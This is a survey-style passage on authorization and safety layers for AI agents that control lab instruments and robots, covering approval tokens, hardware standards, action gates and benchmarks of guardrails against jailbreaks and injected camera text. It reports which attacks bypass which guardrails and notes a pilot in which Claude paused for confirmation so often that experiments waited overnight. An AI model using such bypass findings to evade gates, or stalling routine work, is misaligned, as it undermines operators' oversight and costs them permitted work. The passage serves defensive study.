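In Zhu and colleagues' Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), a research agent plans experiments and sends tasks to an instrument agent. The instrument agent is the bridge to one machine, translating tasks into the device's own commands and tracking its state, calibration and reservations. A human safety authority approves dangerous tasks. A laboratory with several instruments can add a coordinator, the only component with a view of the whole workflow.

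Each instrument agent publishes an InstrumentCard, which resembles an A2A Agent Card but includes physical properties. The laboratory signs the card, so a research agent can detect a forgery. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an X-ray diffractometer, which measures crystal structure by scanning a sample through a range of angles. In shortened form, the card describes the scan like this:

```json
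{"id": "powder-scan",
 "inputSchema": {
   "twoThetaStart": {"unit": "deg", "minimum": 5, "maximum": 120}},
 "physicalLimits": {"interlocks": ["shutter", "doorClosed"],
                    "maxPower": "2.2 kW"},
 "safetyClass": "S1", "consumesSample": true, "reversible": true}
```

An interlock blocks a machine unless some condition holds, such as a door being closed. The instrument agent must reject any task that exceeds the physical limits or is sent after the instrument's calibration has expired. Every quantity has a unit, which prevents confusion between degrees and radians.

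The card marks the scan as both reversible and consuming the sample. Both labels might be reasonable for a powder the laboratory has plenty of. But a research agent that checked only `reversible` could use up the last of a rare sample without asking anyone.

A research agent can also send a goal in ordinary language. The instrument agent replies with a proposed task and its assumptions, such as that a "fine" scan means steps of 0.01 degrees. If the goal is only "scan this sample", it asks for the missing angles. The machine does nothing until the research agent submits a structured task. This would reveal the choices that an ordinary MCP bridge leaves to the model, but the research agent may still confirm a bad proposal. Zhu and colleagues describe this step as a reliability measure, not a safety guarantee.

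### Leases and task states

The research agent needs an exclusive lease before it can change anything on a shared instrument. If another agent requests one while the lease is held, the instrument agent refuses and reports who holds it and when it expires. This would keep two agents from running the same liquid handler at once.

The holder must renew the lease before it expires, so a crashed agent cannot block the instrument forever. Each new lease gets a higher number than the last, which lets the instrument agent reject a late task from a previous holder. Anyone with a currently valid lease or credential for the instrument can trigger an emergency stop, even if someone else holds the lease.

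A lease can include a spending limit. The diffractometer's card lists a scan at $8, so a $100 limit would allow 12 scans and block the thirteenth. This restrains an agent that repeats an expensive step all night, but it would not stop a series of cheap doses from overflowing a flask, because the limit applies only to spending.

Leases have two weaknesses. First, an agent could keep others from getting an exclusive lease by constantly renewing a shared-read lease. Several agents can hold shared-read leases to watch the instrument, but nobody can get an exclusive lease while any shared-read lease is active. Zhu and colleagues rely on expiry and the coordinator's rules to prevent hoarding, but expiry does not stop constant renewal, and a laboratory with one instrument may have no coordinator. Second, a lease restricts only agents that go through the instrument agent, so a program that reaches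 the device through the vendor's software could ignore it.

LAP keeps A2A's eight task states and adds three for physical work. A task in `safety-hold` is waiting for human approval, one in `sample-wait` is waiting for a sample to arrive, and one in `paused-fault` has stopped because an interlock tripped. LAP allows a task to resume automatically from `paused-fault`, which is convenient after a sensor glitch but would be dangerous if the interlock had tripped because someone opened the door and reached inside.

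### Approving 60 °C and submitting 90 °C

Every operation on an InstrumentCard has one of four safety classes.

| Class | Operations | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stop and abort | None, always allowed |
| S1 | Routine, reversible and harmless | None |
| S2 | Costly, hard to reverse, or using up an irreplaceable sample | A fresh authorization token or a standing grant |
| S3 | Hazardous, such as lasers, high voltage, radiation or robots near people | A token signed by a safety authority, and a report that the interlocks are in place |

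The token identifies the task, instrument, operation and approver. It also contains an expiry time, a single-use number and a hash of the parameters. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. LAP uses SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always produces the same string, and in practice nobody can find a second text that produces that string.

Suppose that a laboratory classifies heating a reactor as S2 and gives no standing grant.

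1. The research agent submits a task to heat reactor 2 to 60 °C. The instrument agent confirms that this is within the reactor's limits, puts the task in `safety-hold` and asks for approval.
2. A person sees the temperature, the side effects and the hazard class, and signs a token.
3. The research agent passes the token to the instrument agent, which checks the signature and the expiry time. It then computes the hash of the task it is about to run and compares it with the hash in the token.
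4. The two match, so the instrument agent records the token's number as used and starts the heater.

Now suppose that, instead of the approved task, the research agent submits 90 °C with the token for 60 °C. The two hashes are

h₆₀ = SHA-256(reactor 2, heat, 60 °C)

h₉₀ = SHA-256(reactor 2, heat, 90 °C)

The token contains h₆₀, but the instrument agent computes h₉₀, so it refuses with the error `SafetyTokenInvalid`. The research agent can't replace the hash in the token, because any change would invalidate the approver's signature.

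| Request sent with the token for 60 °C | Hash | Token already used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor 2 to 60 °C | Matches | No | Runs |
| Reactor 2 to 90 °C | Differs | No | Refused |
| Reactor 3 to 60 °C | Differs | No | Refused |
| Reactor 2 to 60 °C again | Matches | Yes | Refused |

The last row is a replay. The signature is genuine, the hash matches and the token may not have expired, but the instrument agent finds its number in the list of used tokens. Once the token expires, the instrument agent can delete the number, because the time check will block any later attempt. The same rule prevents an approved dose from going into the flask twice if a reply is lost and the request is repeated. The list has to survive a restart, because an instrument agent that crashed and lost it would accept the token again until the expiry time.

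The instrument agent converts units to a standard form before hashing. A request for 333.15 kelvin would pass because it equals 60 °C, but a request for 60 °F would fail.

The hash covers the request but not what is in the reactor. If the approver believed the reactor held water and someone has since replaced the water with acetone, which boils at 56 °C, the token is still valid. *AuthGuard-R* uses signatures for whole robot missions, which raises the same question of what the signer knew.

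### What LAP leaves to people and hardware

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an approver who signs a request without reading it defeats the scheme. They require the request to show readable values, because a person can't tell from a hash what they are approving, and they recommend rate limits and a second approver for S3 operations.

Fatigue makes careless approval more likely. If an overnight experiment had 200 S2 steps and each took 30 seconds to review, someone would spend 100 minutes on approvals, in short interruptions throughout the night. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping S3 operations rare and using standing grants for frequent S2 operations. This reduces the number of approvals, but a person no longer approves the exact settings for the most frequent steps. Under a standing grant to heat the reactor up to 100 °C, the agent could choose 90 °C without asking.

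A laboratory that wants fewer approval requests also has a reason to label a hazardous operation S1. The card's signature would still be genuine, so checking it would not reveal the wrong label. The proposed remedy is a shared list that sets a minimum safety class for each type of operation on each type of instrument. Version 0.1 does not define these types, and Zhu and colleagues say that the community work on them has not begun, so cards cannot yet be checked against such a list.

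A compromised instrument agent is worse, because it can ignore tokens, run any command and report that an open door is closed. Zhu and colleagues concede that no message format can constrain such an agent, so they rely on physical interlocks as the last line of defence.

A compromised research agent has less freedom. It can do anything in class S1 and anything a person has approved, and LAP records each action under the agent's identity. It could still combine permitted steps into something harmful, for example by making a compound that reacts with air and then sending it to an instrument open to the air. LAP lets the first instrument attach a warning to its result, and the coordinator and the next instrument must check that warning before loading the sample. Zhu and colleagues say that this protection depends on a coordinator when a hazard spans several instruments.

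All of this is a design, and Zhu and colleagues state that its benefits rest on argument. Their next step is a simulated diffractometer that would run on a laptop. Automated tests would confirm, among other things, that changing any approved parameter invalidates the token. That part is the easiest to get right, while testing whether a tired person notices a wrong temperature would take an experiment with people.

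LAP also transfers poorly to mobile robots. It puts movement near people in class S3, so an agent would need a signed token for every trip across a busy warehouse.

### Approving the whole experiment at once

Some laboratory systems require approval less often. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a researcher approves the limits of a whole measurement campaign and then enables it. Within those limits, the agent chooses what to measure next, but it can't change the limits or send commands to the instrument. Laboratory software validates and logs every request. In replays of archived data that allowed enough measurements, the agent found the best condition earlier than a random order would on average. This shows that an agent can be useful within such limits, but it doesn't test whether the limits hold against an agent that tries to get around them.

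*PUDA* (2026) describes another laboratory system, in which agents write the procedures but only human-reviewed driver code can operate the hardware. The system can ask for human approval before a command moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or consumes a sample. Much laboratory work involves these actions, so the number of requests could become a problem here too.

Consent rules are also not enough for some operations. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tests agents on virtual instruments and leaves out risky operations such as changing the temperature of a cryostat, a device that keeps samples extremely cold. According to the paper, including them would require safety interlocks as well as the system's consent rules.

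### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) on 27 August 2026. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a handful of companies had access. The project began with HHMI Janelia, a biology research campus. Any model can use the standard.

MHS provides a standard driver, the software between a computer and a device. The driver offers simple commands to read a value, such as the current temperature, or write one, such as a new target. It also makes the device discoverable in a common format. Someone who knows the machine adds tags in ordinary language, including facts not available through its software interface, such as the weight of a robot arm. An agent can also interview that person and write the tags. The driver uses the tags to produce a reference file listing what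 the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

An agent can control the device through MCP, a command line or code files. All three use the driver, so a limit set in the driver should apply to all of them. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends putting limits below the driver where possible, in the device's firmware or control system. It also advises facilities to treat an agent as a fallible operator and to make out-of-range requests fail closed.

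A driver enforces a limit even when the number is wrong. If a technician types 90 instead of 60, the driver will allow 90. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that a driver can't infer accurate limits or guarantee that the tags are complete. The interview adds another risk, because an agent that misunderstands an answer could set the wrong limit for every agent that uses the machine later. LAP's cards can be wrong in the same way, but each has a signature that shows which laboratory vouched for it.

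Code files are for work that is too long or too fast for a model to direct step by step. Anthropic describes how Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it understood how the adjustments affected the beam. Claude then wrote a script that aligns the laser with one command. People can read and test such a script before using it, and a note planted in front of the camera can't redirect it, because no language model interprets the image while the script runs. But nobody reconsiders the plan if the situation changes, and the script may keep running after the agent has crashed.

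### What the MHS pilots tested

The best-documented pilot is QuEra's work on restoring a drifting laser. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by the technology consultancy noze, a team of four had spent months on a recovery script that worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. Four instances of Claude then revised it overnight in hundreds of cycles. One suggested a change, one wrote the code, one ran it on the real laser and one studied the log.

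The new script took about six seconds. In a blind test with induced disturbances, it restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials, the published 99.3%. No agent took part in that test, so the result is good evidence that the agent-written script works, but it does not measure how safely an agent operates a laser during the hundreds of attempts that precede such a script.

QuEra also found that Claude often paused for confirmation before steps it judged slightly risky, so some experiments waited all night for an answer. The team preferred this to an agent that was too bold. These delays are the opposite problem to operator fatigue, and they suggest that laboratories will be tempted to approve more steps in advance.

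The pilot at Carnegie Mellon University included the only published test of safe behaviour. Its researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers, then created six faults:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a busy reader
- a disconnected camera
- an unreachable device
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six faults before any device moved. Six is a small sample, and a system that caught only 60% of such faults would still pass six independent trials about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The choice of faults matters more, because each was present before the run began and none involved a command outside a device's limits, a wrong limit or an agent that someone had misled. The result is therefore better evidence that the equipment-readiness checks work than that the driver's limits do, though noze treats it as evidence for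 the limits.

Such checks would not have been enough at Genentech, because the foam that Claude mistook for a software problem formed while the procedure was running.

### What is still missing from MHS

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no details of authentication, permissions for different roles, network isolation, driver integrity or audit logs. These may exist in the unpublished specification. Without them, an intruder who reached the driver could use every function within its limits, and someone who replaced the driver could remove the limits.

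*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists further needs, including certified interlocks, emergency stops that do not depend on the model, and a declaration of which commands are safe to repeat. It also calls for reporting the age and uncertainty of each sensor reading. LAP already requires results to include calibration and uncertainty.

Anthropic has promised to develop safety evaluations with its partners and a roadmap for physical safety. It also says it will publish findings from the preview when it makes MHS open source. On 29 August, noze found no official repository, licence, conformance tests or written security model. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that Anthropic had announced no release date or plan for governing the standard. In November, Anthropic's announcement page still described the open-source release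 as a future step, though the page may have been out of date. Until the specification is public, outsiders can't check what "enforced" means for a particular limit.

### Robot Context Protocol

LAP and MHS began in laboratories, while *Robot Context Protocol (RCP)* (Lee and Lau, 2025) presents a protocol for robots that run ROS 2. RCP reduces a robot's functions to four operations: read, write, execute and subscribe. For example, a client sends `read /sensor/pose` to get the robot's position or `execute /action/move_to` to move it. Adapters translate requests from MCP, A2A and web dashboards into this form.

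RCP is stricter than rosbridge in some useful ways. It checks each message against the schema for its path and uses access lists to control who may use each path. An agent can't publish to `/cmd_vel` unless the developer has given that topic a path. Commands return a status, such as accepted, in progress, completed or failed. In one of Lee and Lau's examples, RCP rejects a navigation request because the same action is already in progress. If an agent lost the reply to a request and sent it again, this check would prevent a repeated movement as long as the first was still under way.

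A less reassuring example is the path `/param/speed_limit`, which lets a client change the robot's maximum speed. An agent with permission to write there can raise its own limit to the highest value the schema allows, so an integrator should make that path read-only for agents.

RCP also puts clients into separate namespaces, such as `/tenant/alpha` and `/tenant/beta`, so that several agents can work at once. This keeps one client from reading another's data, but two valid `move_to` commands can still conflict if both namespaces control the same wheels. RCP has no equivalent of LAP's lease to prevent such conflicts.

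Lee and Lau describe the protocol as robust and secure, but they report no experiment. Their paper contains no measured delays, no attacks and no trial with a robot.

### Preconditions in DIARC

Most checks in LAP, MHS and RCP compare a request with fixed limits. DIARC, a robot control system from Tufts University, also compares the request with the robot's current model of the world. Scheutz and Krause connect DIARC to language-model agents through MCP and A2A in *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols*.

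Every DIARC action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which should be true afterwards. To pick up an object, the robot must be able to see and reach it, and afterwards the robot should be holding the object. MCP alone does not enforce such conditions. In DIARC, the MCP tool submits a goal, and the control system checks the preconditions before moving the arm.

Suppose a user asks for the blue bottle. The model first calls `findObject`, which searches the camera's view and returns an identifier such as `physobj_7`. It then calls `pickUp` with that identifier. If another object has blocked the view in the meantime, DIARC refuses and reports that `physobj_7` is not visible. The model can search again or ask the user for help. This check handles one kind of stale observation because it uses the robot's latest information instead of the model's.

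The tool also waits until the goal has ended, then returns the goal's status. In the published code, an error in the connection to the control system produces the status "unknown". That is more useful than the "success" message from `publish_once`.

Preconditions cover only what someone has written down and what the robot can perceive. The two preconditions for picking up an object would allow the robot to pick up a knife beside a child. A rule that required a clear path would pass even if a worker were kneeling in the aisle below the camera's view.

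Scheutz and Krause tested the MCP bridge with Qwen3-8B, a small model running on their own computers. They report that the model usually found the right sequence of tools and that DIARC's checks caught the choices the robot could not carry out. They do not report the number of trials or a success rate.

The A2A bridge runs on TRADE, DIARC's middleware, which can call a monitoring program before and after any request. In Scheutz and Krause's example, a planning agent asks a robot to deliver a package. A monitor detects that the route crosses a restricted biosafety area, blocks the task and reports which rule it would break. The planner asks for another route, and the monitor approves it. The monitor can block a task without either agent's cooperation, but it would miss any command that reached the motors without passing through TRADE. Scheutz and Krause present the example as an illustration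 and report no test of it.

They propose measuring how many unsafe requests such a system blocks and how often the agent then finds a safe alternative, but have not yet done so. They also leave open how to authenticate outside agents, and note that attacks through a robot's MCP connection can have physical consequences.

### SINT, RCAN and URML

Three small open projects add ideas that the larger designs lack. Almost everything known about them comes from their own developers.

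SINT (2026) puts physical limits into the authorization token. A token can specify a maximum speed, a maximum force and a permitted area, and an agent that passes it on can narrow these limits but not widen them. Every request goes through one gateway, which assigns it to one of four tiers. Reading a sensor needs no approval, but publishing velocity commands to `/cmd_vel` needs a review. A one-metre drive that takes 50 velocity messages could therefore generate 50 approval requests unless one approval covers the series.

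The README also describes the tiers inconsistently. According to its text, a person in the workspace raises an action by one tier, but its formula takes the highest of the action's basic tier and several adjustments. With a basic tier of 2 and an adjustment of 1, the formula gives 2 instead of 3.

SINT's developers report 1,772 passing software tests and a delay of about 3 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests on a laptop. They cite the ROSClaw experiments as their "empirical case", but those experiments tested ROSClaw's own validator. SINT had one star on GitHub in April 2026.

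RCAN's *Physical AI Safety* describes a protocol that rejects an action if the model's reported confidence is too low. The example settings require 0.85 for navigation and 0.90 for handling objects. These thresholds may block actions when the model is unsure, but a model misled by a planted note can be both confident and wrong. The settings also require 0.50 for emergency stops, so under the stated rule, the protocol would reject a stop if the model reported a confidence of 0.40. LAP's S0 class avoids this by always permitting a stop.

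RCAN better handles agents that pass on each other's instructions. Each robot that forwards a command adds a signed record of the person it acts for, up to four steps, and the receiving robot checks every signature. If a planning agent invented a task after reading a malicious delivery note, it would have to name a person with the right permissions in that record. An agent working for such a person could still misuse that person's name.

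RCAN's developers say its mechanisms run on physical robots. They list measurements of rejection rates and delays as "in progress", so there is no published evidence yet of how well the mechanisms work.

URML is a language for describing a robot's whole plan. In the Open Robotics forum thread *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, its maintainer says that URML checks the complete program against the robot's abilities and the site's safety rules before anything moves. A limit on individual commands might stop a bad plan at its fifth action, after the robot has carried out the first four. URML would reject the plan at the start if its rules cover the hazard. A site can also set stricter rules than the manufacturer's.

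In a reply, the maintainer of a separate testing tool argues that checks on a plan should be accompanied by tests that monitor the robot's movements. In the maintainer's simulations, three types of attack caused no safety violations in 50 runs, but another type broke the same robot's control model. The text of an attack was therefore a poor predictor of whether the robot would do something dangerous. The maintainer has run no trials on real hardware and warns against citing the results as proof of what happens there.

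## Can software judge each action before it runs?

An action gate is a component that allows, alters or refuses a proposed action before it reaches the machine. ROSClaw's validator is a simple gate that only compares each call with an allowlist and two speed limits. More advanced gates are designed to assess whether an action is dangerous in the robot's current surroundings, or whether it belongs to the task the user requested. Some use fixed rules or logical formulas, while others use a second model.

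### Rules for single commands

The simplest check runs a few lines of code on each command. Before a robot switches on a microwave, for example, the code could confirm that no metal object is inside. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls this a symbolic guardrail and contrasts it with a neural guardrail, in which a trained model makes the decision. An engineer can prove that a symbolic guardrail will always block a certain action, whereas a neural one can only make the action less likely.

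Hong and colleagues studied the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks for software agents with a fixed job, such as airline customer service. Symbolic rules could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks. One airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken. On one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

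Enforcing the rules in code often increased the number of completed tasks and did not reduce it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a clear refusal lets the agent try a safe alternative. This may work less well on a robot, since some models in the ROSClaw experiments kept sending the blocked command unchanged.

The 74% figure probably doesn't apply to robots either, and the same study's review of benchmarks excluded robotics papers. An airline's database records whether a flight has departed, but a robot has to infer from a camera image whether there is metal in the microwave. If it infers wrongly, the gate will apply its rule to a wrong fact, even if it enforces the rule perfectly.

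AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules. An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement mechanism, according to *guardscope*, a study of which actions gates check (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026). For the microwave, the trigger could be a call to switch it on, the predicate "a metal object is inside", and the enforcement mechanism a refusal.

### Rules for whole plans

A rule on single commands would stop the microwave only after the robot had put the spoon inside. A gate that reads the whole plan can refuse it before the first step. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always" and U for "until". The microwave rule becomes

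G(on(microwave) → ¬inside(metal, microwave))

This means that at every step, if the microwave is on, no metal is inside. A rule can also fix the order of two steps. The formula ¬pour U cup_in_place forbids pouring until a cup is in place.

RoboGuard, from the five researchers who developed RoboPAIR, uses formulas of this kind. A language model adapts general safety rules to the current scene and writes them in temporal logic. RoboGuard then compares the robot's plan with the formulas, and if the plan violates any of them, the planner has to produce a new plan. The comparison is exact, but the language model might leave out a hazard when it writes the formulas. Hong and colleagues make the same objection to several software-agent guardrails, whose rules also come from language models.

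### A second model as judge

Nobody can write a rule for every combination of objects in a kitchen, so other gates use a trained model to judge whether an action is safe. Llama Guard 3 Vision is one such model, designed to screen conversations about images. Choi and colleagues describe their model, EMBGuard, as the first built for robots. Given a picture of the scene and one proposed action, it returns a verdict on safety, a risk category chosen from seven (such as fire or electric shock), and a description of the hazard.

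Choi and colleagues trained two versions of EMBGuard, with two and four billion parameters, on 15,100 pairs of images and actions. The examples vary either the image or the action, one change at a time. Watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but watering it with the strip gone is safe, and so is moving the strip. A model that flags every image containing a power strip would get many of these examples wrong. Choi and colleagues report that EMBGuard performs about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, with far fewer false alarms. Matching GPT-5.1 is a modest standard, because it did little better than guessing on their test.

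PROTEA, another model-based gate, judges a plan one step at a time. MADRA has several language-model agents debate a request before reaching a verdict. RoboSafe uses both a language model, which writes safety conditions, and software, which tests each small movement against them.

### Six guardrails and five attacks

The developers of these guardrails, including RoboGuard, all reported strong results in their own tests, but the tests were too different to compare. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, with either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 as its planner.

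They took 300 harmful instructions and disguised each one in five ways: the three BadRobot methods, RoboPAIR, and POEX, which adds a short string of optimized text to the instruction. Another 300 instructions were harmless household tasks.

The bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened. The hazard rate is the share in which the harm happened in the simulator. The table gives both as percentages, averaged over the five attacks, for guardrails that received only text. The last column gives the percentage of harmless tasks that each guardrail blocked when DeepSeek was the planner.

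| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass, GPT-4o | Hazard, GPT-4o | Bypass, DeepSeek | Hazard, DeepSeek | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48 | – | 42 | – |
| Llama Guard | Instruction | 40 | 20 | 40 | 18 | 3 |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 33 | 20 | 32 | 17 | 18 |
| MADRA | Instruction | 22 | 13 | 48 | 25 | 6 |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82 | 24 | 93 | 24 | 3 |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80 | 36 | 80 | 32 | 4 |
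| RoboSafe | Each action | 7 | 6 | 23 | 15 | 75 |

Wang and colleagues rank RoboSafe as the strongest defence, but it interfered with harmless tasks almost as often as it did with attacks. With GPT-4o as the planner, it intervened in about 93% of attacks and 91% of harmless tasks. The robot completed 11% of the harmless tasks with RoboSafe and 65% with no guardrail. Intervention also did not always prevent harm. Under the POEX attack, the hazard rate (4.4%) was slightly higher than the bypass rate (4.0%), so in at least one case harm occurred even though RoboSafe had intervened.

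Although it was made for chatbots, Llama Guard separated attacks from harmless tasks much better, blocking about 60% of the attacks and 3% of the harmless tasks. It missed 15% of RoboPAIR's requests but 67% of requests that a BadRobot method had reworded to sound innocent. EMBGuard, by contrast, missed 65% of RoboPAIR's requests and 8% of requests that insisted on an action.

With DeepSeek, RoboGuard supposedly intervened in only 7% of attacks, yet the hazard rate fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues credit replanning, which they say steers the robot away from harm even when RoboGuard misses the violation at first. But their definition of intervention includes asking for a new plan. They may have counted an attack as a bypass whenever RoboGuard eventually accepted some plan, even a harmless one. If so, the hazard rate, which RoboGuard roughly halved, is the fairer measure of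 its effect.

MADRA's bypass rate rose from 22% to 48% when the planner changed. AgentSpec let about 80% of attacks through with either planner. That figure probably reflects the rules loaded for the test as much as AgentSpec itself, because a rule gate can stop only the actions its rules cover.

The benchmark may make all six look better than they are. RoboPAIR refined its requests against the planner, and none of the attacks adapted to the guardrail. An attacker who could test requests against the whole system would probably find more that get through. The results also come from a simulator, and for tasks without a defined end state, GPT-4o judged whether the harm had occurred.

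### When images weaken a guardrail

In the same benchmark, Llama Guard and EMBGuard both missed more attacks when Wang and colleagues gave them the robot's camera image as well as the text. The image should have helped, since many hazards depend on the robot's surroundings. The table gives the bypass rates with GPT-4o as the planner.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
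| Llama Guard | Instruction | 40.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama Guard | Plan | 44.4% | 66.1% |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 33.1% | 64.1% |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 38.0% | 66.2% |

DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suspect that the image, which mostly shows an ordinary room, dilutes the warning signs in the text and makes the model more likely to answer "safe".

The image did reduce false alarms when EMBGuard checked plans, cutting the share of harmless tasks it blocked from 31.1% to 19.4%. But EMBGuard also became worse at telling attacks from harmless tasks, so making it stricter by adjusting a threshold would not fully correct the problem. With text alone, it stopped 62% of attacks and 31% of harmless tasks, a gap of 31 percentage points. The image shrank that gap to 14 points.

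EMBGuard may have been at a disadvantage because its training images looked like photographs, while the benchmark's came from a simulator. It had also been trained to recognize dangerous arrangements of objects, not disguised requests. The result therefore doesn't show that images are useless to a guardrail, but it is a reason for integrators to test one with and without the camera before relying on it. Wang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the text, or checking text and image separately and comparing the verdicts.

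### A safe delivery to the wrong room

All six guardrails check for danger, so they can miss an attack that makes a robot do something safe but unauthorized. *AuthGuard-R*, by Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava, gives the example of a hospital robot that must carry a medicine package from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera captures a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and everything should be delivered to Station 103. The robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anyone or breaking a speed limit, but nobody with authority has changed the destination.

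Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. Let X be 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, S be 1 if every action is safe and A be 1 if the mission authorizes every action. The attack succeeds when

X × S × (1 − A) = 1

A safety gate checks only S, so they add a second gate for A. An action runs only if both gates accept it.

First, software turns the operator's request into a mission, a structured record that names the robot, the permitted actions, the objects, the places, the numerical limits and the expiry time. The operator checks and signs this record. If the request is ambiguous, the software has to ask for clarification. For example, "Bring the package to the office" can't become a mission until someone specifies which package and which office.

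The language model then plans the task. Other software converts each proposed action into a standard format and labels where every value came from, such as the operator, a trusted sensor or text in a camera image. The authorization gate checks the following, in order:

1. The operator's certificate is valid and the signature matches the mission.
2. The mission has the correct format and has not expired.
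3. The mission is still active, so nobody has completed or revoked it.
4. The mission names this robot.
5. The action, object, places, numbers and sources of information are all within the mission.
6. The action has the approvals it needs.

The trip to Station 103 fails at step 5 because the signed destination is Station 101, and text from a camera cannot authorize a change. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new version of the mission, which the gate will accept.

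The number of approvals depends on the risk. Driving along a public corridor might need only the operator's approval, while driving in a restricted area would also need a supervisor's. Disabling a safety interlock could require approval from several people in a larger group. The model cannot reduce the number of approvals by describing the action differently, because the gate assesses risk from the standard action type.

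If the authorization gate accepts the action, it adds an entry to a log and passes the action to the safety gate. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would alter every later hash. Someone could still delete the whole log, so the gate periodically signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service. The log would provide the evidence that Nagaraja and colleagues found missing from their robot's design.

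### Tests, costs and failures

The researchers first wrote 11 unauthorized but physically safe actions and seven legitimate ones. A safety gate alone inevitably allowed all 11 because they were designed to be safe. The two gates together blocked all 11 and allowed the seven legitimate ones.

They then tested whether real models would propose such actions. In half of the 240 trials, the injected text followed a fixed template. In the other half, a second copy of the model rewrote the text after reading the planner's last answer.

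| Planner | Attack text | Planner followed it | Gate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The two planners differed greatly, but the gate refused all 109 unauthorized actions. Claude swapped one object for another in 17 of 20 trials, but neither planner activated a tool outside the mission.

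The perfect score confirms only that the code works, much as ROSClaw's 100% did, because the test counted an action as unauthorized if it changed something fixed in the signed mission, and that is what the gate checks. A miss in an early run is more informative. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the signed mission didn't include that condition, so the gate let the robot return without it. After the researchers added the condition, the gate refused the same action. A gap like this would be just as dangerous in a working robot's mission, where people might not notice it until after the robot had acted.

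The gate also depends on accurate information about the robot. If the robot's software places it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate can approve an action in the wrong room.

*AuthGuard-R* describes its computing cost with formulas but reports no measured delay. If the gate verifies the signature once and then remembers the result, the average cost per action in a plan of n actions is

(signature + hash)/n + policy checks + logging

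In a plan of 20 actions, the signature therefore adds one-twentieth of its computing time per action. The policy checks are mostly simple comparisons, and waiting for a supervisor would probably take far longer than any of the computing. The researchers haven't yet run the gate in ROS 2, in a simulator or on a robot, so its effect on a moving machine is unknown.

The gate fails closed for ordinary actions, refusing them if a signature is invalid, information is out of date or the policy-checking software has an error. If the gate crashes, the robot must not fall back on the model's unchecked commands. The exceptions are a few emergency actions that the operator authorizes in advance, which could include stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help.

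The exception allows attacks based on false alarms. If the robot may stop whenever it hears a warning, the hidden-speaker attack that Steinberg and Gal studied would still work. The design limits emergency actions to certain conditions, but if those conditions are too strict, the robot could fail to stop in a real emergency.

### Where should the gate sit?

Developers have put gates in the agent's software, in the bridge, and in a separate layer above ROS 2, and some researchers want them in the middleware. The information available to a gate depends on where it is placed.

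| Place | Information available | What the gate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The user's request and the model's plan | Commands from every other program |
| Bridge | The tool call, with its units and limits | Commands that arrive by another route |
| Middleware | Messages from all programs that use it, and their timing | The user's request, and commands sent through a vendor's own driver |
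| Controller | The final command and the measured motion | The purpose of the movement |

Lee, Chae and Park (2026) argue for middleware in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*. They say a learned model affects a robot in three ways at once. Its output changes the robot's path, its computing time affects when other programs can run, and its messages use network capacity. A controller, a processor's scheduler and a network device each manage one of these effects. The middleware is the lowest layer with some control over all three.

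In one example, a steering command would have been safe if it had arrived on time, but the model takes too long to compute it and the robot has moved by the time it arrives. The steering filter finds a stable path, the scheduler records a late task, and the network carries a large message. No component combines these facts, so the robot carries out the unsafe command.

Lee and colleagues propose that every model come with a file that declares its limits. In their example, a model may command forward speeds from 0 to 1.5 metres per second, 100 times a second. It has 8 milliseconds to compute each command, and the network has 2 milliseconds to deliver it. The middleware would check every message before publishing it, reserve computing time and network capacity, and switch to a simpler, verified controller if the model broke its limits. The model would regain control only after it had stayed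 within its limits for some time.

They also explain that a separate layer above ROS 2 is not enough, because it can check calls to named functions but some models produce a continuous stream of movements instead. Both kinds of output pass through the same publishing step in ROS 2, so a check there would cover both.

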